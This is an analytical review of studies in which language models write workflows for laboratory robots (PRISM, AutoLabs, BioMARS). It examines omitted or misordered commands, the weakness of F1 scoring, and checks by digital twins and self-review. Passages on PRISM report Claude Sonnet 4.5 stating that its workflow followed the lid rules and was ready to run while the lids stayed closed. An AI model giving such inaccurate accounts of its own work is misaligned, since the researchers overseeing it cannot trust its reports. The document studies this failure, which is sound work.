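In experiments at Argonne National Laboratory, described in *PRISM*, Hsu, Setty and colleagues (2026) had language models write a PCR workflow for six instruments, then tested the workflows in a simulation of the whole room. The workflows repeatedly lacked lid commands.

### Six instruments and one plate

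An OT-2 fills the wells. A sealer covers the plate with film, a thermocycler copies the DNA, a peeler pulls the film off, and a Hidex plate reader measures the fluorescence. A robotic arm on a rail carries the plate from one instrument to the next. The instruments don't all hold the plate in the same orientation. To move it between two that differ, the arm has to set it down at an exchange station and pick it up in the other orientation.

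PRISM first writes a plan in English, using four agents that run on the same language model with different instructions. WebSurfer finds a published procedure, and a planner turns it into numbered steps with volumes and wells. A critique agent then looks for missing information and volumes that don't add up, and a validator corrects the plan and returns it to the critique agent. Because the same model writes and checks the plan, the critique is not fully independent of it.

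Next, a model translates the plan into a Python program for the OT-2 and a workflow file for the other machines. The workflow first runs in a digital twin of the laboratory. If something goes wrong, the model receives the error message and rewrites the file. Once the workflow passes, a researcher reads it before it goes to the real instruments.

### Valid commands in an impossible order

The workflow file uses the format of MADSci, Argonne's orchestrator. MADSci represents every instrument as a node, which accepts the same kinds of request whatever the make of the machine (Lewis, Ginsburg and colleagues, *MADSci*, 2026). A workflow is a list of steps in a fixed order, each specifying a node, an action and any details the action needs, such as where to pick up a plate and where to put it down. MADSci's documentation describes the software as a beta version in which most core functions work.

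Before running a workflow, MADSci checks that the file has all the required fields, that the robots it names exist in the laboratory, that each robot can perform the requested action, and that the details are of the expected kind. The fragment below, simplified from a workflow written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, passes all of these checks. The full workflow is in the *Supplementary Information for PRISM* (2026).

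```text
transfer      exchange station -> thermocycler
open          thermocycler
close         thermocycler
run program   thermocycler, program 5
open          thermocycler
```

The arm exists, it can transfer plates, and the thermocycler is a valid destination, but the thermocycler's lid is still closed when the arm arrives. Checking each step separately won't reveal this, because the lid's position depends on earlier steps.

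MADSci has some of the parts that a stronger check would need. Nodes can report their state, and the scheduler uses those states when selecting which step to run. Optional components track where plates and supplies are. MADSci's *workflow guide* shows how to make a step conditional, for example so that it runs only if an earlier status check returned "ready", but the workflow's author has to write that condition. Some other control software avoids the problem by providing combined commands that include opening the lid.

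### Two missing actions out of eighteen

Hsu and colleagues gave six models, all from 2025, the same English plan for a qPCR experiment with four wells, two with DNA and two no-template controls. Each model also received a description of the instruments and the file format, and had one attempt at writing the files. A correct workflow has 18 actions, shown here with the two most important for this test in bold.

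| Actions | Commands |
|---|---|
| 1 | run the liquid-handling program on the OT-2 |
| 2–4 | move the plate to the exchange station, move it to the sealer, seal it |
| 5–10 | **open the thermocycler**, move the plate to the exchange station, move it into the thermocycler, close, run, open |
| 11–13 | move the plate to the exchange station, move it to the peeler, peel it |
| 14–18 | **open the reader**, move the plate into it, close, run, open |

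Only GPT-5 wrote a workflow that could run, though it included one harmless extra plate move. The other five models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite. None of their workflows opened the thermocycler or the reader before the arm brought the plate.

The group scored each workflow with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

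TP is the number of correct actions, FP the number of extra ones and FN the number of missing ones. Opus 4.1 got 16 actions right, added nothing and left out two:

F1 = (2 × 16) / (2 × 16 + 0 + 2) = 32/34 = 0.94

The arm would push the plate against a closed lid at action 7, ending the experiment, even though the F1 score is close to perfect. F1 gives every action the same weight, so a missing command that wrecks the run lowers the score as much as one that hardly matters.

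An action-by-action comparison in the January preprint by Hsu and colleagues shows that only Opus 4.1 left out the two commands altogether. The other four models wrote an "open" command for each device but put it after the plate transfer, as in the fragment above. F1 counts a misplaced command twice, once as missing and once as extra. For Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that gives 32/36, or about 0.89, which the preprint lists as 0.88. These three score lower than Opus 4.1, although all four workflows would fail at the same point. Flash-Lite scored 0.82, which is what four missing actions and two extra ones would give (28/34).

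Hsu and colleagues describe all of these errors as omitted commands, but in four of the five cases it would be more accurate to say that the command came too late. The difference affects which checks would work. A program that only counted "open" commands would accept Sonnet 4.5's workflow, because it contains the right number of them.

The group attributes the errors to weak long-range planning, saying the models did not anticipate that these two devices need an extra command before the arm can use them. But according to the *Supplementary Information for PRISM*, the prompt already stated that both devices must be open before a plate can go in or come out. Sonnet 4.5 even ended its reply with a summary saying that the workflow followed the rules on lids.

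The layout of Sonnet 4.5's file suggests another explanation. The model divided the workflow into blocks with headings, and it put the plate's transfer to the thermocycler in one block and all of the thermocycler's commands in the next. As a result, the first "open" command came after the transfer. This is a guess based on a single file, but it would explain why the command was present but in the wrong place.

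Whether the lid error causes a crash also depends on how the last run ended. The correct workflow leaves both lids open, because nothing closes the thermocycler after the arm removes the plate, and the final action opens the reader. If nobody closed them before the next run, a workflow with the error would run without crashing, and the laboratory could easily conclude that the workflow was sound.

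Each model had only one attempt in this test. A model that made the lid error half the time would have an even chance of passing, so GPT-5's perfect score is weak evidence that it is reliable. Five of the six models made the error, which is better evidence that the problem was common in 2025. The stronger models now available to laboratories may well make this error less often, but the experiment didn't include them.

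### Running the workflow in a digital twin

The group built the digital twin in Omniverse, NVIDIA's simulation platform. They started with three-dimensional drawings of the instruments, either the manufacturers' or public ones, which had no moving parts. They added solid surfaces that register collisions, and joints in positions measured on the real machines. They then measured the room and arranged the simulated instruments to match.

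MADSci controls the simulated laboratory with the same software as the real one, except for the modules that pass its commands to each instrument. A crash in the simulation is therefore good but not conclusive evidence that MADSci would send the same command in the real laboratory. A real instrument might reject the command, and the simulation replaces the modules that would report the rejection.

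The twin ignores expected contact, such as the gripper touching the plate it is picking up, and reports any other collision. It also raises an error if the arm reaches for a plate that isn't there, tries to put down a plate it isn't holding, or must move beyond its reach. The arm moves only between preset positions, and the group wanted the twin to match the real room closely enough to be useful, not exactly. The twin should therefore detect a closed lid easily but may miss a plate that is a millimetre out of line.

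When a collision occurs, MADSci stops the run and the model gets an error message. For Sonnet 4.5's workflow, the message identified the failed transfer and contained the text "Collision between microplate and bio_biometra3_96" (bio_biometra3_96 is the thermocycler's name in the software). It didn't mention the lid, so the model had to infer the cause from the rules in its prompt.

GPT-5's workflow passed on the first simulation run. Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro needed two runs, while Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash needed three. Each run stops at the first collision, so the error message covered the thermocycler but not the reader, which had the same problem. Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected both devices anyway. Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected only the reported error, so their second runs stopped at the next one. Flash-Lite misdiagnosed the first error and introduced new ones,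 but its third version passed.

These results show that the twin can find a lid error and that a model can fix it from the error message alone. The number of rounds the weaker models needed depends partly on how the simulator reports errors. If it listed every closed lid at once, they might need only one repair.

### The seal that stayed on

The third version of Flash-Lite's code produced no errors in simulation, but it still lacked the command to peel the film off the plate before the reader measured it. The English plan listed peeling as a separate numbered step. A researcher noticed the omission and wrote an error message by hand, and the model added the command in the fourth version.

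The twin didn't flag the error because a sealed plate fits into the reader just as well as an unsealed one, so nothing collides. On the real instruments this would probably be a silent failure, since the reader would measure through the film and still return a number for every well. The written rules wouldn't have caught it either, because they include the peeler's need for a sealed plate but not the reader's need for an unsealed one.

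A comparison between the plan and the workflow should catch this kind of omission, because the peeling step has no counterpart in the file. ProtoPilot's second gate makes a comparison of that sort between its written procedure and its code. Another option is to track the condition of the plate and the lids. A short program could do this without any physics:

```python
lid = {"thermocycler": "closed", "reader": "closed"}
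sealed = False

for n, step in enumerate(workflow, start=1):
    if step.action == "open":
        lid[step.device] = "open"
    elif step.action == "close":
        lid[step.device] = "closed"
    elif step.action == "transfer":
        for place in (step.source, step.target):
            if lid.get(place) == "closed":
                raise RuntimeError(f"action {n}: {place} is closed")
    elif step.action == "seal":
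        sealed = True
    elif step.action == "peel":
        sealed = False
    elif step.action == "run_assay" and sealed:
        raise RuntimeError(f"action {n}: plate is still sealed")
```

This sketch would reject all five faulty workflows, including the Flash-Lite version that passed the simulation. It assumes that both lids start closed, which is safe even if the last run left them open. But it catches only the errors that someone has written a rule for. A digital twin can also find collisions that nobody thought of, such as the arm hitting a neighbouring machine, and that is the better reason for the considerable work of building one.

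Liquids are a much larger gap. The twin does not simulate them, and the workflow treats the whole liquid-handling program as one action out of 18. If that program never added master mix, the omission would cause no collision, and the workflow could still match the 18-action list perfectly because the list includes only the command to run the program. A high F1 score on this test is therefore no evidence that the wells contain the right reagents.

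Sonnet 4.5's liquid-handling program, which is in the supplement, contains all 20 transfers in the plan. These add up to 40 µL in each of the four wells, with DNA in two of them and extra water in the other two. The model wrote this complete program for the OT-2 in the same reply in which it got both lids wrong.

The Opentrons visualization tool tracks liquid volumes and tip use during a simulated protocol, which Argonne's twin does not. Because the tool shows the robot's deck and the twin shows the room around it, a laboratory that used both could catch more missing steps than with either one alone.

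The preprint and the published version, which came out in May 2026, report the same range of F1 scores on the 18-action test and the same number of simulation runs, but they differ in what they propose to do about liquids. In the preprint, Hsu and colleagues suggested simulating viscosity, evaporation and contamination. In the published version, they instead suggest watching the liquid with sensors or cameras during a real run, so that the system can stop early if, say, a dispense fails. That would help with failed deliveries of liquid, which a simulation before the run can't predict. It would help with a transfer missing from the code only if the monitor had a list of the transfers that should take place.

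### Asking the model to check its own work

A digital twin takes effort to build, and a model might be able to find these errors by rereading its own workflow instead. Hsu and colleagues tested this with Sonnet 4.5 and no simulator. They made the task harder by using two plates, one after the other, and supplied a plan that could not be carried out because it left both plates in the reader at the same time.

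The first version had several faults. It moved plates into the thermocycler and the reader without opening those instruments, moved plates between instruments in mismatched orientations, and ended with both plates in the reader. The group asked the model to check its work for mistakes.

Sonnet 4.5 identified the conflict over the reader and moved the first plate to the exchange station, but the second plate had to pass through that station. When asked to review the workflow again, the model identified this second conflict and sent the first plate back to the OT-2. After a final review, it reported that the workflow was correct and ready to run, although the lids were still closed when the plates arrived and the orientations still didn't match.

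The model resolved the conflict of two plates in one place, which takes some reasoning, but missed the easier lid rule, which was a single sentence in the standard instructions. Hsu and colleagues conclude that reasoning from text alone was not enough and that checking physical feasibility requires a simulation. The model's reasoning from text did fall short, but finding the lid errors doesn't require a simulation, because the short program above would find them from the text of the workflow.

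This was also one conversation with one model, and the requests to review the work were general. A checklist with an item for each lid, which is closer to how the AutoLabs system checks its protocols, might have worked better, as might a separate model reading the file for the first time. The experiment is still a clear warning against accepting a model's statement that its own workflow is ready. The first two reviews each found a real conflict, which could make that final statement more convincing to someone who had followed the exchange.

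The group did not report giving Sonnet 4.5 the simulator's error messages for the two-plate task. That comparison would have been useful because the three simulation runs the model needed for one plate don't show how many it would need for two.

### Planning with one agent or four

The lid errors arose when models translated a finished plan into commands. If the plan lacks a reagent, the commands will lack it too, even if the translation is perfect. Hsu and colleagues therefore tested the planning stage separately, using five of the six models and excluding Flash-Lite.

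The researchers compared the four-agent system with a single agent that did the whole job from one prompt, and they tested two kinds of prompt. A constrained prompt supplied the volumes, the wells and the exact wording of each step. An open-ended prompt gave the goal and practical limits such as the deck layout, and left the model to work out the rest. The system could correct each plan up to three times.

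The group judged constrained plans on six criteria and open-ended plans on eight. These included correct volumes, the right reagents in the test and control wells, exactly three thermocycling steps and the required wording. The preprint gives these F1 scores:

| Model | Four agents, constrained | One agent, constrained | Four agents, open-ended | One agent, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
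| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.67 |

In the workflow test, F1 was based on actions, but all of the scores here fit a formula based on criteria. A plan that meets k of n criteria scores 2k/(n + k), so meeting four out of six gives 8/10, or 0.80. A plan missing one reagent transfer and a plan missing ten would each fail the reagent criterion once and lose the same amount, as would a plan with incorrect wording.

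Wording is also the main reason the other models look so far behind GPT-5. GPT-5 produced a fully correct plan in all four settings, and needed corrections only as a single agent with the open-ended prompt. Opus 4.1 did so in one setting, after two rounds of correction, and the other three models never did. These four models failed the wording criterion in every setting, and Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that some plans failed because of minor formatting problems. The plan goes next to a language model, which could probably interpret a step worded slightly differently.

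Across the four models other than GPT-5, a single agent scored higher on average than four agents, with 0.86 against 0.77 on constrained prompts and 0.64 against 0.54 on open-ended ones. The single agent did better in five of the eight comparisons, the four-agent system in two, and one was a tie. These scores don't support the group's conclusion that four agents were more accurate than one for most of these models.

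The reagent criterion is the most relevant to missing steps, and its results are more favourable to the four-agent system. With open-ended prompts, three of the system's five plans put the right reagents in the test and control wells, while none of the single-agent plans did, including GPT-5's. With constrained prompts, all five single-agent plans succeeded, as did four of the five four-agent plans. Separate agents may therefore help when the prompt leaves out which liquids go where, but the evidence is weak because each group had only five plans.

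The constrained prompt for the single agent stated how many liquid-handling steps the plan should have and how much water each control well needed. The prompts for the four agents gave no step total and left the planner to work out the extra water. A model can use the total to check its plan for missing steps, so this difference in prompts may account for some of the single agent's lead.

For the PCR benchmark, Hsu and colleagues used a plan that GPT-5 had written with four agents and a constrained prompt as the answer key. GPT-5's score of 1.00 in that setting therefore comes from comparing the plan with itself. An experimental biologist had checked the plan, so the key is probably correct, but another model could have lost marks for an equally good plan written differently. A key written by a biologist before any model had tried the task would have been a fairer basis for ranking the models.

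### Reagents missing from a longer plan

The group also tried a longer procedure, Cell Painting, which involves staining different parts of cells with fluorescent dyes and photographing them under a microscope. Each well goes through many more additions and washes than in qPCR. Their order also matters, whereas the reagents of a qPCR reaction can be added in any order.

Hsu and colleagues report that single agents frequently left out reagents or put steps in the wrong order as the plan grew longer, while the four-agent system produced a complete and well-ordered plan. This is the study's most direct evidence of liquids missing from model-written plans. The group gives no count of the omissions, so it is unclear whether a typical plan lacked one reagent or several.

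The explanation is also uncertain. Hsu and colleagues credit the division of work between agents, but the two systems also differed in their access to the staining kit's instructions. In the four-agent system, WebSurfer looked them up online, whereas the single agent's prompt told it to "recall or infer" the details and fill any gaps with stated assumptions. A person working from memory would also be more likely to forget a dye. Separating the two explanations would require giving the single agent the same instructions and seeing whether the omissions disappeared.

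All six models translated a finished Cell Painting plan into a correct workflow of commands at the first attempt, including the five that had made the lid error in PCR. The group attributes this to Cell Painting involving fewer kinds of robot and little of the coordination between them that had caused the errors. So a longer experiment isn't necessarily harder to translate. Difficulty seems to depend on how many devices need preparing before the arm can use them.

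The models did differ on one instruction, which was to seal the plate and store it at 4 °C indefinitely. The incubator's documentation didn't describe storage without an end time, so five models sealed the plate and left a note asking the researcher to arrange the storage. GPT-5 put the plate in the incubator for 24 hours and left a note about changing the duration. Hsu and colleagues regard the five models' response as a cautious reading of the documentation. That is reasonable if someone is there to read the note, but in an unattended laboratory the plate would sit at room temperature until a person arrived.

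A biologist reviewed the Cell Painting plan, but the group didn't run it on real instruments because the laboratory had no automated plate washer or suitable microscope.

### The run on real instruments

PRISM's first real runs used coloured liquids in a different Argonne laboratory. It made patterns similar to Coscientist's, such as a diagonal and alternating rows, and added a rainbow checkerboard.

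The qPCR experiment then ran from start to finish on the real instruments without human help. Hsu and colleagues used a commercial master mix called Luna. The wells with DNA gave a strong signal, the controls stayed at background level, and the readings were consistent with those a scientist got doing the same experiment by hand.

The bright wells are good evidence that nothing essential was missing from them, because they could not have glowed without master mix, primers, DNA and a full run through the thermocycler's cycles. The dark controls are weaker evidence, because a control well that never received master mix would also be dark. The plan included no separate check that the control wells were full.

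The models also had fewer steps to write, and so fewer to omit, because the temperatures, cycle times and optical settings were already stored in the instruments. The workflow ran program 5 on the thermocycler and a stored program called `PCR_Final_Results` on the reader. Using stored programs may also have hidden a mistake. The English plan in the supplement specifies an absorbance reading, which measures how much light a sample blocks, but the dye has to be measured by fluorescence. The real run returned fluorescence values, presumably because the reader's stored program was set up to measure them.

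This was a single successful experiment on a workflow that had already been through simulation and human review. It shows that the complete process can work, but estimating a failure rate would take many more runs. Hsu and colleagues also report that the models still struggled with complicated volume calculations and with transfers from many wells to many others. The qPCR plan is not a hard test of either, because it has only four wells and a handful of reagents.

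## AutoLabs: a model that checks its own protocol

In the PRISM experiments, a model reviewed its own two-plate PCR workflow and marked it ready to run while the lids were still closed. AutoLabs, a system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in Washington State, can review every protocol it writes in this way. In *AutoLabs*, Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2026) compared 20 configurations of the system on five chemistry tasks, using two kinds of self-check or none.

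### From a request to an instrument file

AutoLabs writes protocols for Big Kahuna, an Unchained Labs liquid handler that also dispenses powders and can cap, heat and stir vials. According to PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026), a scientist and an engineer can spend weeks turning one experiment into steps for this robot.

With AutoLabs, the scientist describes the experiment in ordinary language and answers questions about it. A supervisor agent divides the work among five others. They clarify the request, calculate amounts, assign chemicals to vials, choose processing steps such as heating, and write the final list of steps. Each step gives an action, a plate and a value for every vial:

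```text
Add methanol (ul) to vials in Plate 1. {A1: 162.02, A2: 162.02}
Set Cap vials in Plate 1. {A1: 1, A2: 1}
Set StirRate to 700 rpm in Plate 1. {A1: 700, A2: 700}
```

The calculating agent can call four Python functions. One of them works out how much of two chemicals a solution needs. Suppose a 2 mL vial should contain acetic acid and methanol in equal parts, at a combined 4 moles per litre. That is 0.004 moles of each, and

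volume = moles × molar mass / density

gives 229 µL of acetic acid and 162 µL of methanol. The catalyst solution takes another 100 µL, and water fills the remaining 1,509 µL.

The arithmetic is dependable, but the inputs are less so. A language model supplies the densities. According to the paper's results section, the molecular weights come from PubChem, a public database, but according to its methods section, a model supplies those too. The agent also has to pass the right name to the function. In one task it entered "ammonia" instead of "28% ammonia", and the function returned the wrong concentration.

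After the self-check, the user picks hardware options such as the size of the pipette tip. Rule-based code then converts the list into the XML file that Big Kahuna reads, although a model still fills in some chemical properties. Panapitiya and colleagues chose rule-based code because models make mistakes when writing long instrument files. The code prevents most syntax errors but can't restore a step missing from the list.

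The robot's limits, such as a stirring maximum of 700 rpm and a rule that vials need caps before heating, are in the model's instructions rather than in code. The group acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee the model will follow them. Because the steps have a fixed format, a short program could enforce the cap rule in the same way as the lid rules sketched for PRISM.

### Two ways of checking

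The guided self-check takes the model through seven reviews, one after another. In each, the model looks at one aspect of the protocol and corrects the steps if necessary:

1. Does the protocol add each chemical in as few steps as possible?
2. Are solids in milligrams and liquids in microlitres?
3. Are the delays long enough for heating, stirring and vortexing (shaking the vials to mix them)?
4. Do the plate size and vial positions match the vials?
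5. Are the solvents suitable and their volumes correct?
6. Are transfers between plates clear and accurate?
7. Does each addition have the right tags for the dispensing method?

The unguided self-check uses a single prompt. The model receives its original instructions, the whole conversation and the finished steps, and looks for any mistake. It reports whether the steps need changing, gives its reasons and returns a corrected list. If it made changes, the software repeats the review, up to five times, so the review ends when the model judges that no more changes are needed or when it reaches that limit. Panapitiya told Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Inside AutoLabs*, that checking can continue until the system is confident no errors remain.

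"Unguided" is a slightly misleading name, since this prompt also mentions common errors. The main difference is that the model considers everything at once.

None of the seven guided reviews is a general search for missing steps. The review of delays comes closest, but it starts from heating and stirring steps already in the protocol. None of the reviews prompts the model to check whether an unstirred reaction needs stirring, or whether a hot plate should cool afterwards.

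### Measuring steps and amounts separately

The five tasks were preparing calibration samples, mixing battery electrolytes, synthesizing an imine on one plate, running an esterification across two plates, and running a version of the esterification with six reaction times. The expert protocols have 6, 11, 17, 21 and 15 steps, respectively. Each configuration attempted each task ten times, for 1,000 protocols in all. No person took part. When AutoLabs requested more information, the software replied, "Please use your best judgment and proceed".

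The group calculated an F1 score by comparing the generated steps with the expert's, ignoring the amounts. For the amounts, they used a normalised error:

nRMSE = √(mean of (generated amount − correct amount)²) / (largest correct amount − smallest correct amount)

The mean covers every combination of chemical and vial, and a chemical that the protocol never adds counts as zero. The two scores therefore respond to different mistakes:

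| Mistake | Step F1 | Amount error (nRMSE) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical never added | falls | rises |
| Wrong amount of a chemical | unchanged | rises |
| Stirring or capping left out | falls | unchanged |
| Water added in three portions, total correct | falls | unchanged |

As in PRISM, a protocol can have a high F1 despite a serious omission. An imine protocol that omitted three of the expert's 17 steps (starting the stirrer, stopping it and cooling the plate) but matched the rest would have an F1 of 28/31, or 0.90. The paper's abstract describes an F1 above 0.89 on difficult syntheses as approaching the expert procedures.

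The software tolerates small spelling differences between names, which can hide a missing step. For example, a protocol that adds methanol twice and never adds ethanol might get credit for the ethanol step, because the names differ by one letter. The missing ethanol would still show up in the amount error.

### The effects of reasoning, agents and checks

Panapitiya and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, which reasons step by step before answering. Both are now well behind the best available models. The choice of model had the largest effect on amounts. Using o3-mini throughout instead of GPT-4o reduced nRMSE by 75% in the single-agent system and 83% in the multi-agent one.

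In the electrolyte task, one ingredient comes as a 1% solution, so reaching 0.4% in a 500 µL vial takes 200 µL of that solution. GPT-4o treated the solution as the pure ingredient, which would mean adding 2 µL, a hundredth of the correct amount. This error would make the experiment wrong even if the protocol included every step.

Reasoning did much less for the steps. In the single-agent system, the average F1 rose only from 0.785 to 0.814.

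The benefit of dividing the work among agents is also less clear than the group's conclusions suggest. A single agent with o3-mini, tools and guided checks had the highest average F1 of all 20 configurations, about 0.87. The multi-agent version of this setup had the lowest error in amounts, about 0.03. Panapitiya told Rock-Torcivia that the team moved to several agents because a model loses track of its instructions in a long conversation. But when every agent used o3-mini, the system called the agent responsible for the final list only once in all its runs, since other agents had usually written the list already.

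A mixed multi-agent design, with o3-mini clarifying the request and GPT-4o doing the rest, had a higher average F1 than o3-mini throughout (0.86 against 0.80). Extra steps caused most of that gap. o3-mini often split one addition of water into several, which is inefficient but can still give the right total. The preprint, Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2025), in *AutoLabs*, counts these extra additions in the timed esterification:

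| Multi-agent configuration | Mixed design | o3-mini throughout |
|---|---|---|
| No tools or checks | 0 | 26 |
| Tools | 0 | 24 |
| Tools and guided check | 0 | 6 |
| Tools and unguided check | 26 | 24 |

The guided check removed most of o3-mini's extra steps. The original instructions already prohibited these steps, and the unguided check repeated those instructions, but the model still left the steps in. It followed the rule much more often when one review dealt with that rule alone.

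The unguided check was better at correcting amounts. Compared with configurations that had neither tools nor checks, it reduced nRMSE by 37% for a single GPT-4o agent and by more than half for every other design. But the check always used o3-mini, so a stronger model was reviewing GPT-4o's protocols. Only the configurations that used o3-mini throughout tested self-checking, and their nRMSE also fell by more than half. Tools probably contributed little to that gain, because o3-mini rarely used them.

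### The steps that stayed missing

For the mixed design, the preprint scores chemical additions separately from settings such as stirring and temperature. Across the five tasks, tools and guided checks raised the average F1 from 0.77 to 0.90 for additions but only from 0.78 to 0.81 for settings. In the timed esterification, the F1 for settings was still only 0.57. The guided checks may therefore have done little for the steps that AutoLabs was most likely to leave out.

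The published version reports how often settings were missing, averaged across configurations. When the request gave a clear waiting time, AutoLabs omitted the delay in at most about 3% of cases. For the imine synthesis, where the request said only "overnight", 22% of the delays were missing. The remaining delays differed from the expert's 480 minutes by an average of 340 minutes, although "overnight" could reasonably mean different lengths of time.

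AutoLabs did worse with cooling, leaving out about half of the temperature settings in tasks where the expert protocol cooled the plate to 25 °C but the request didn't mention it. Those protocols have two temperature settings, one to heat and one to cool, so a system that always heated and never cooled would miss exactly half. When the request specified cooling to 25 °C, AutoLabs almost never left it out.

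Some of these omissions are arguably not the model's fault. The instructions had no general rule about cooling after heating, and the automatic replies added no information. A trained operator would probably cool the plate without being told, but a model that doesn't do this by default needs an explicit instruction.

Examples helped in some cases. When the group gave procedures from three similar past experiments to the mixed design, the design's F1 for settings in the timed task rose from 0.49 to 0.63 without tools or checks, and from 0.57 to 0.65 with tools and guided checks. Results on the other tasks were mixed. In the version with tools and checks, the average error in amounts also rose by 0.028.

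A human expert missed some of the same steps. Heather Job, the engineer who operates Big Kahuna, designed the five tasks and then worked through them with AutoLabs as the expert user. Job's corrections improved most of the scores, but Job did not notice that the imine protocol lacked stirring commands, or that the esterification protocol assigned caps and stir rates to the wrong plates. With only one expert, these sessions don't show how often experts in general would miss such errors.

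### What ran on Big Kahuna

With the final version of AutoLabs, every generated file the group tried for the first four tasks loaded into the instrument's software, but files for the timed esterification occasionally failed. The five protocols from Job's sessions all loaded and completed a run in simulation mode. Only the calibration samples and the electrolytes ran on the real robot.

The imine protocol from those sessions had no stirring commands, yet passed the simulation. This is direct evidence that Big Kahuna's simulation mode, like the Opentrons simulator, can accept an incomplete experiment.

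The two real runs show that AutoLabs can turn a request into a run on the hardware. They are weaker evidence that the vials contained the right mixtures, because the group reports no chemical analysis of them. None of the three syntheses, where most of the missing settings occurred, ran on the hardware. PNNL announced that AutoLabs translated the experiments successfully "in every instance". That claim is too strong, because settings were missing and files occasionally failed to load.

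### Can a model find its own omission?

A model that leaves out cooling because it doesn't associate the reaction with cooling will probably miss it again on a second reading. It may also be too ready to accept work that resembles its own. On this argument, the writer and the checker share blind spots, so passing a self-check is weak evidence that the protocol is complete.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence for the second part of the argument. The study tested 37 models as solvers and checkers of problems in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. Strong solvers were especially prone to accept wrong answers from themselves or from related models. Self-checking improved results least, and checking by a model from an unrelated family, which is close to BioMARS's approach, improved them most.

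AutoLabs shows a similar pattern in its water additions. When o3-mini wrote the steps, it wrongly split the water into several additions, and its open-ended review of its own work did not correct this. It introduced the same fault when it reviewed steps that GPT-4o had written. The model seems to have had the same tendency when writing and reviewing, so repeating the review was unlikely to help.

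Self-checking still removed some errors. The guided check cut the extra additions from 24 to 6, and o3-mini's open-ended reviews more than halved its errors in amounts. Lu and colleagues also found that checking helps more with mathematics and logic than with factual recall. That fits AutoLabs fairly well, since a model can redo a calculation from the numbers in the request but cannot work out an unwritten laboratory habit that way.

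Some failures may occur because the model is checking its own work. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often miss errors in their own output that they would catch in text from elsewhere, and put the average blind spot at 64.5%. Words such as "But" or "However" could prompt a correction, which suggests that the models had the knowledge but weren't using it. AutoLabs gives the finished steps back to the model in a new prompt, which may avoid part of this problem by making the steps more like outside text.

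Omissions are also hard to find in work that the checker didn't write. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models both an original document and a shortened copy, and they still struggled to identify what was missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, removed facts from medical notes and gave a model both the note and the transcript of the consultation. The best of eight general-purpose designs flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, so its warnings barely distinguished the two. The checker hadn't written the notes, so shared authorship can't explain the result. Replacing the checker in AutoLabs with a different model might therefore leave much of the problem.

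Fox and colleagues got better results by having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version did much better, catching 36.9% of the omissions with 6.2% false alarms. The general-purpose designs ran with reasoning turned off, so their results may understate what an open-ended review can do.

For AutoLabs, the equivalent would be a list of everything the protocol should contain: each chemical in the request, and for each plate a decision about capping, stirring, heating and cooling. The guided check has the right form but covers different items. A direct test would be to delete one known step from a complete protocol and see whether each kind of check restores it. Panapitiya and colleagues didn't run that test, so we can't tell from their scores how many omissions either check repaired. It would be safer to have an engineer like Job write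 the list than the model, and the engineer could write it once for every protocol on the instrument.

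## BioMARS and a two-model translator: separate checkers over a fixed set of robot commands

In AutoLabs, the same model could write the steps and review them. Two other systems give the review to a separate component, and they let the model build experiments only from operations that engineers have already programmed. One is BioMARS, a cell-culture robot at the University of Science and Technology of China. The other translates written protocols for a robot at the Korea Institute of Machinery & Materials.

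### Eleven functions for growing cells

BioMARS has one arm with a pipette and another with a gripper, plus an incubator, a centrifuge, and stations that hold dishes, tubes and bottles. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe in *BioMARS* how three agents divide the work. The Biologist searches for published procedures and writes a protocol, the Technician turns the protocol into commands, and the Inspector watches the robot through cameras.

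The Technician consists of a code generator and a code checker. The generator, a language model, translates each step into calls to a fixed set of eleven functions. These fetch and discard containers, move dishes in and out of the incubator, add and remove liquid, shake a dish, loosen cells with the pipette, run the centrifuge, pour off the liquid afterwards and resuspend the cells. The checker then compares the calls with each function's specification, corrects arguments of the wrong type and volumes too large for the container, and deletes superfluous commands. Qiu and colleagues call the checker rule-based but don't say whether the rules run as ordinary code or as instructions to another language model.

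Attaching a pipette tip and opening a lid are steps inside `add_liquid` and the rest of the eleven functions, not separate commands, so the model can't leave them out. In the PRISM experiments, by contrast, opening the thermocycler was a separate command, and five of six models failed to give it in time.

A fixed list can also cause omissions. `add_liquid` dispenses the salt solution PBS unless the call specifies another liquid. If a script for changing the growth medium left out the liquid's name, the call would still be valid, but the cells would get no nutrients. A step with no matching function can't appear in the code. One protocol that received full marks in the group's own evaluation requires medium warmed to 37 °C, but no function on the list warms a bottle, so someone has to remember to do it before the run.

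### A missing transfer of growth medium

The group tested the Technician on 300 protocol steps. Using GPT-4o, the code generator alone produced the right instructions 92.4% of the time, and adding the checker raised this to 96.4%. The checker therefore removed about half of the errors. If errors are independent, the chance that a ten-step protocol contains none is

0.924¹⁰ ≈ 0.45 without the checker

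0.964¹⁰ ≈ 0.69 with it

so almost a third of ten-step protocols would still have a mistake somewhere. The accuracy figure combines missing commands with other faults, such as wrong volumes.

One of the corrected errors was a missing liquid. After a centrifuge has packed cells into a pellet at the bottom of a tube, the robot pours off the liquid, and the protocol says to resuspend the pellet in 10 mL of fresh growth medium. A biologist would understand this as two actions, adding the medium and then mixing. The robot's `resuspension` function only mixes, by drawing up and releasing whatever liquid is already in the tube. The correct commands would be roughly

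```text
remove_supernatant(TubeA)
add_liquid("complete growth medium", 10, TubeA)
resuspension(TubeA)
```

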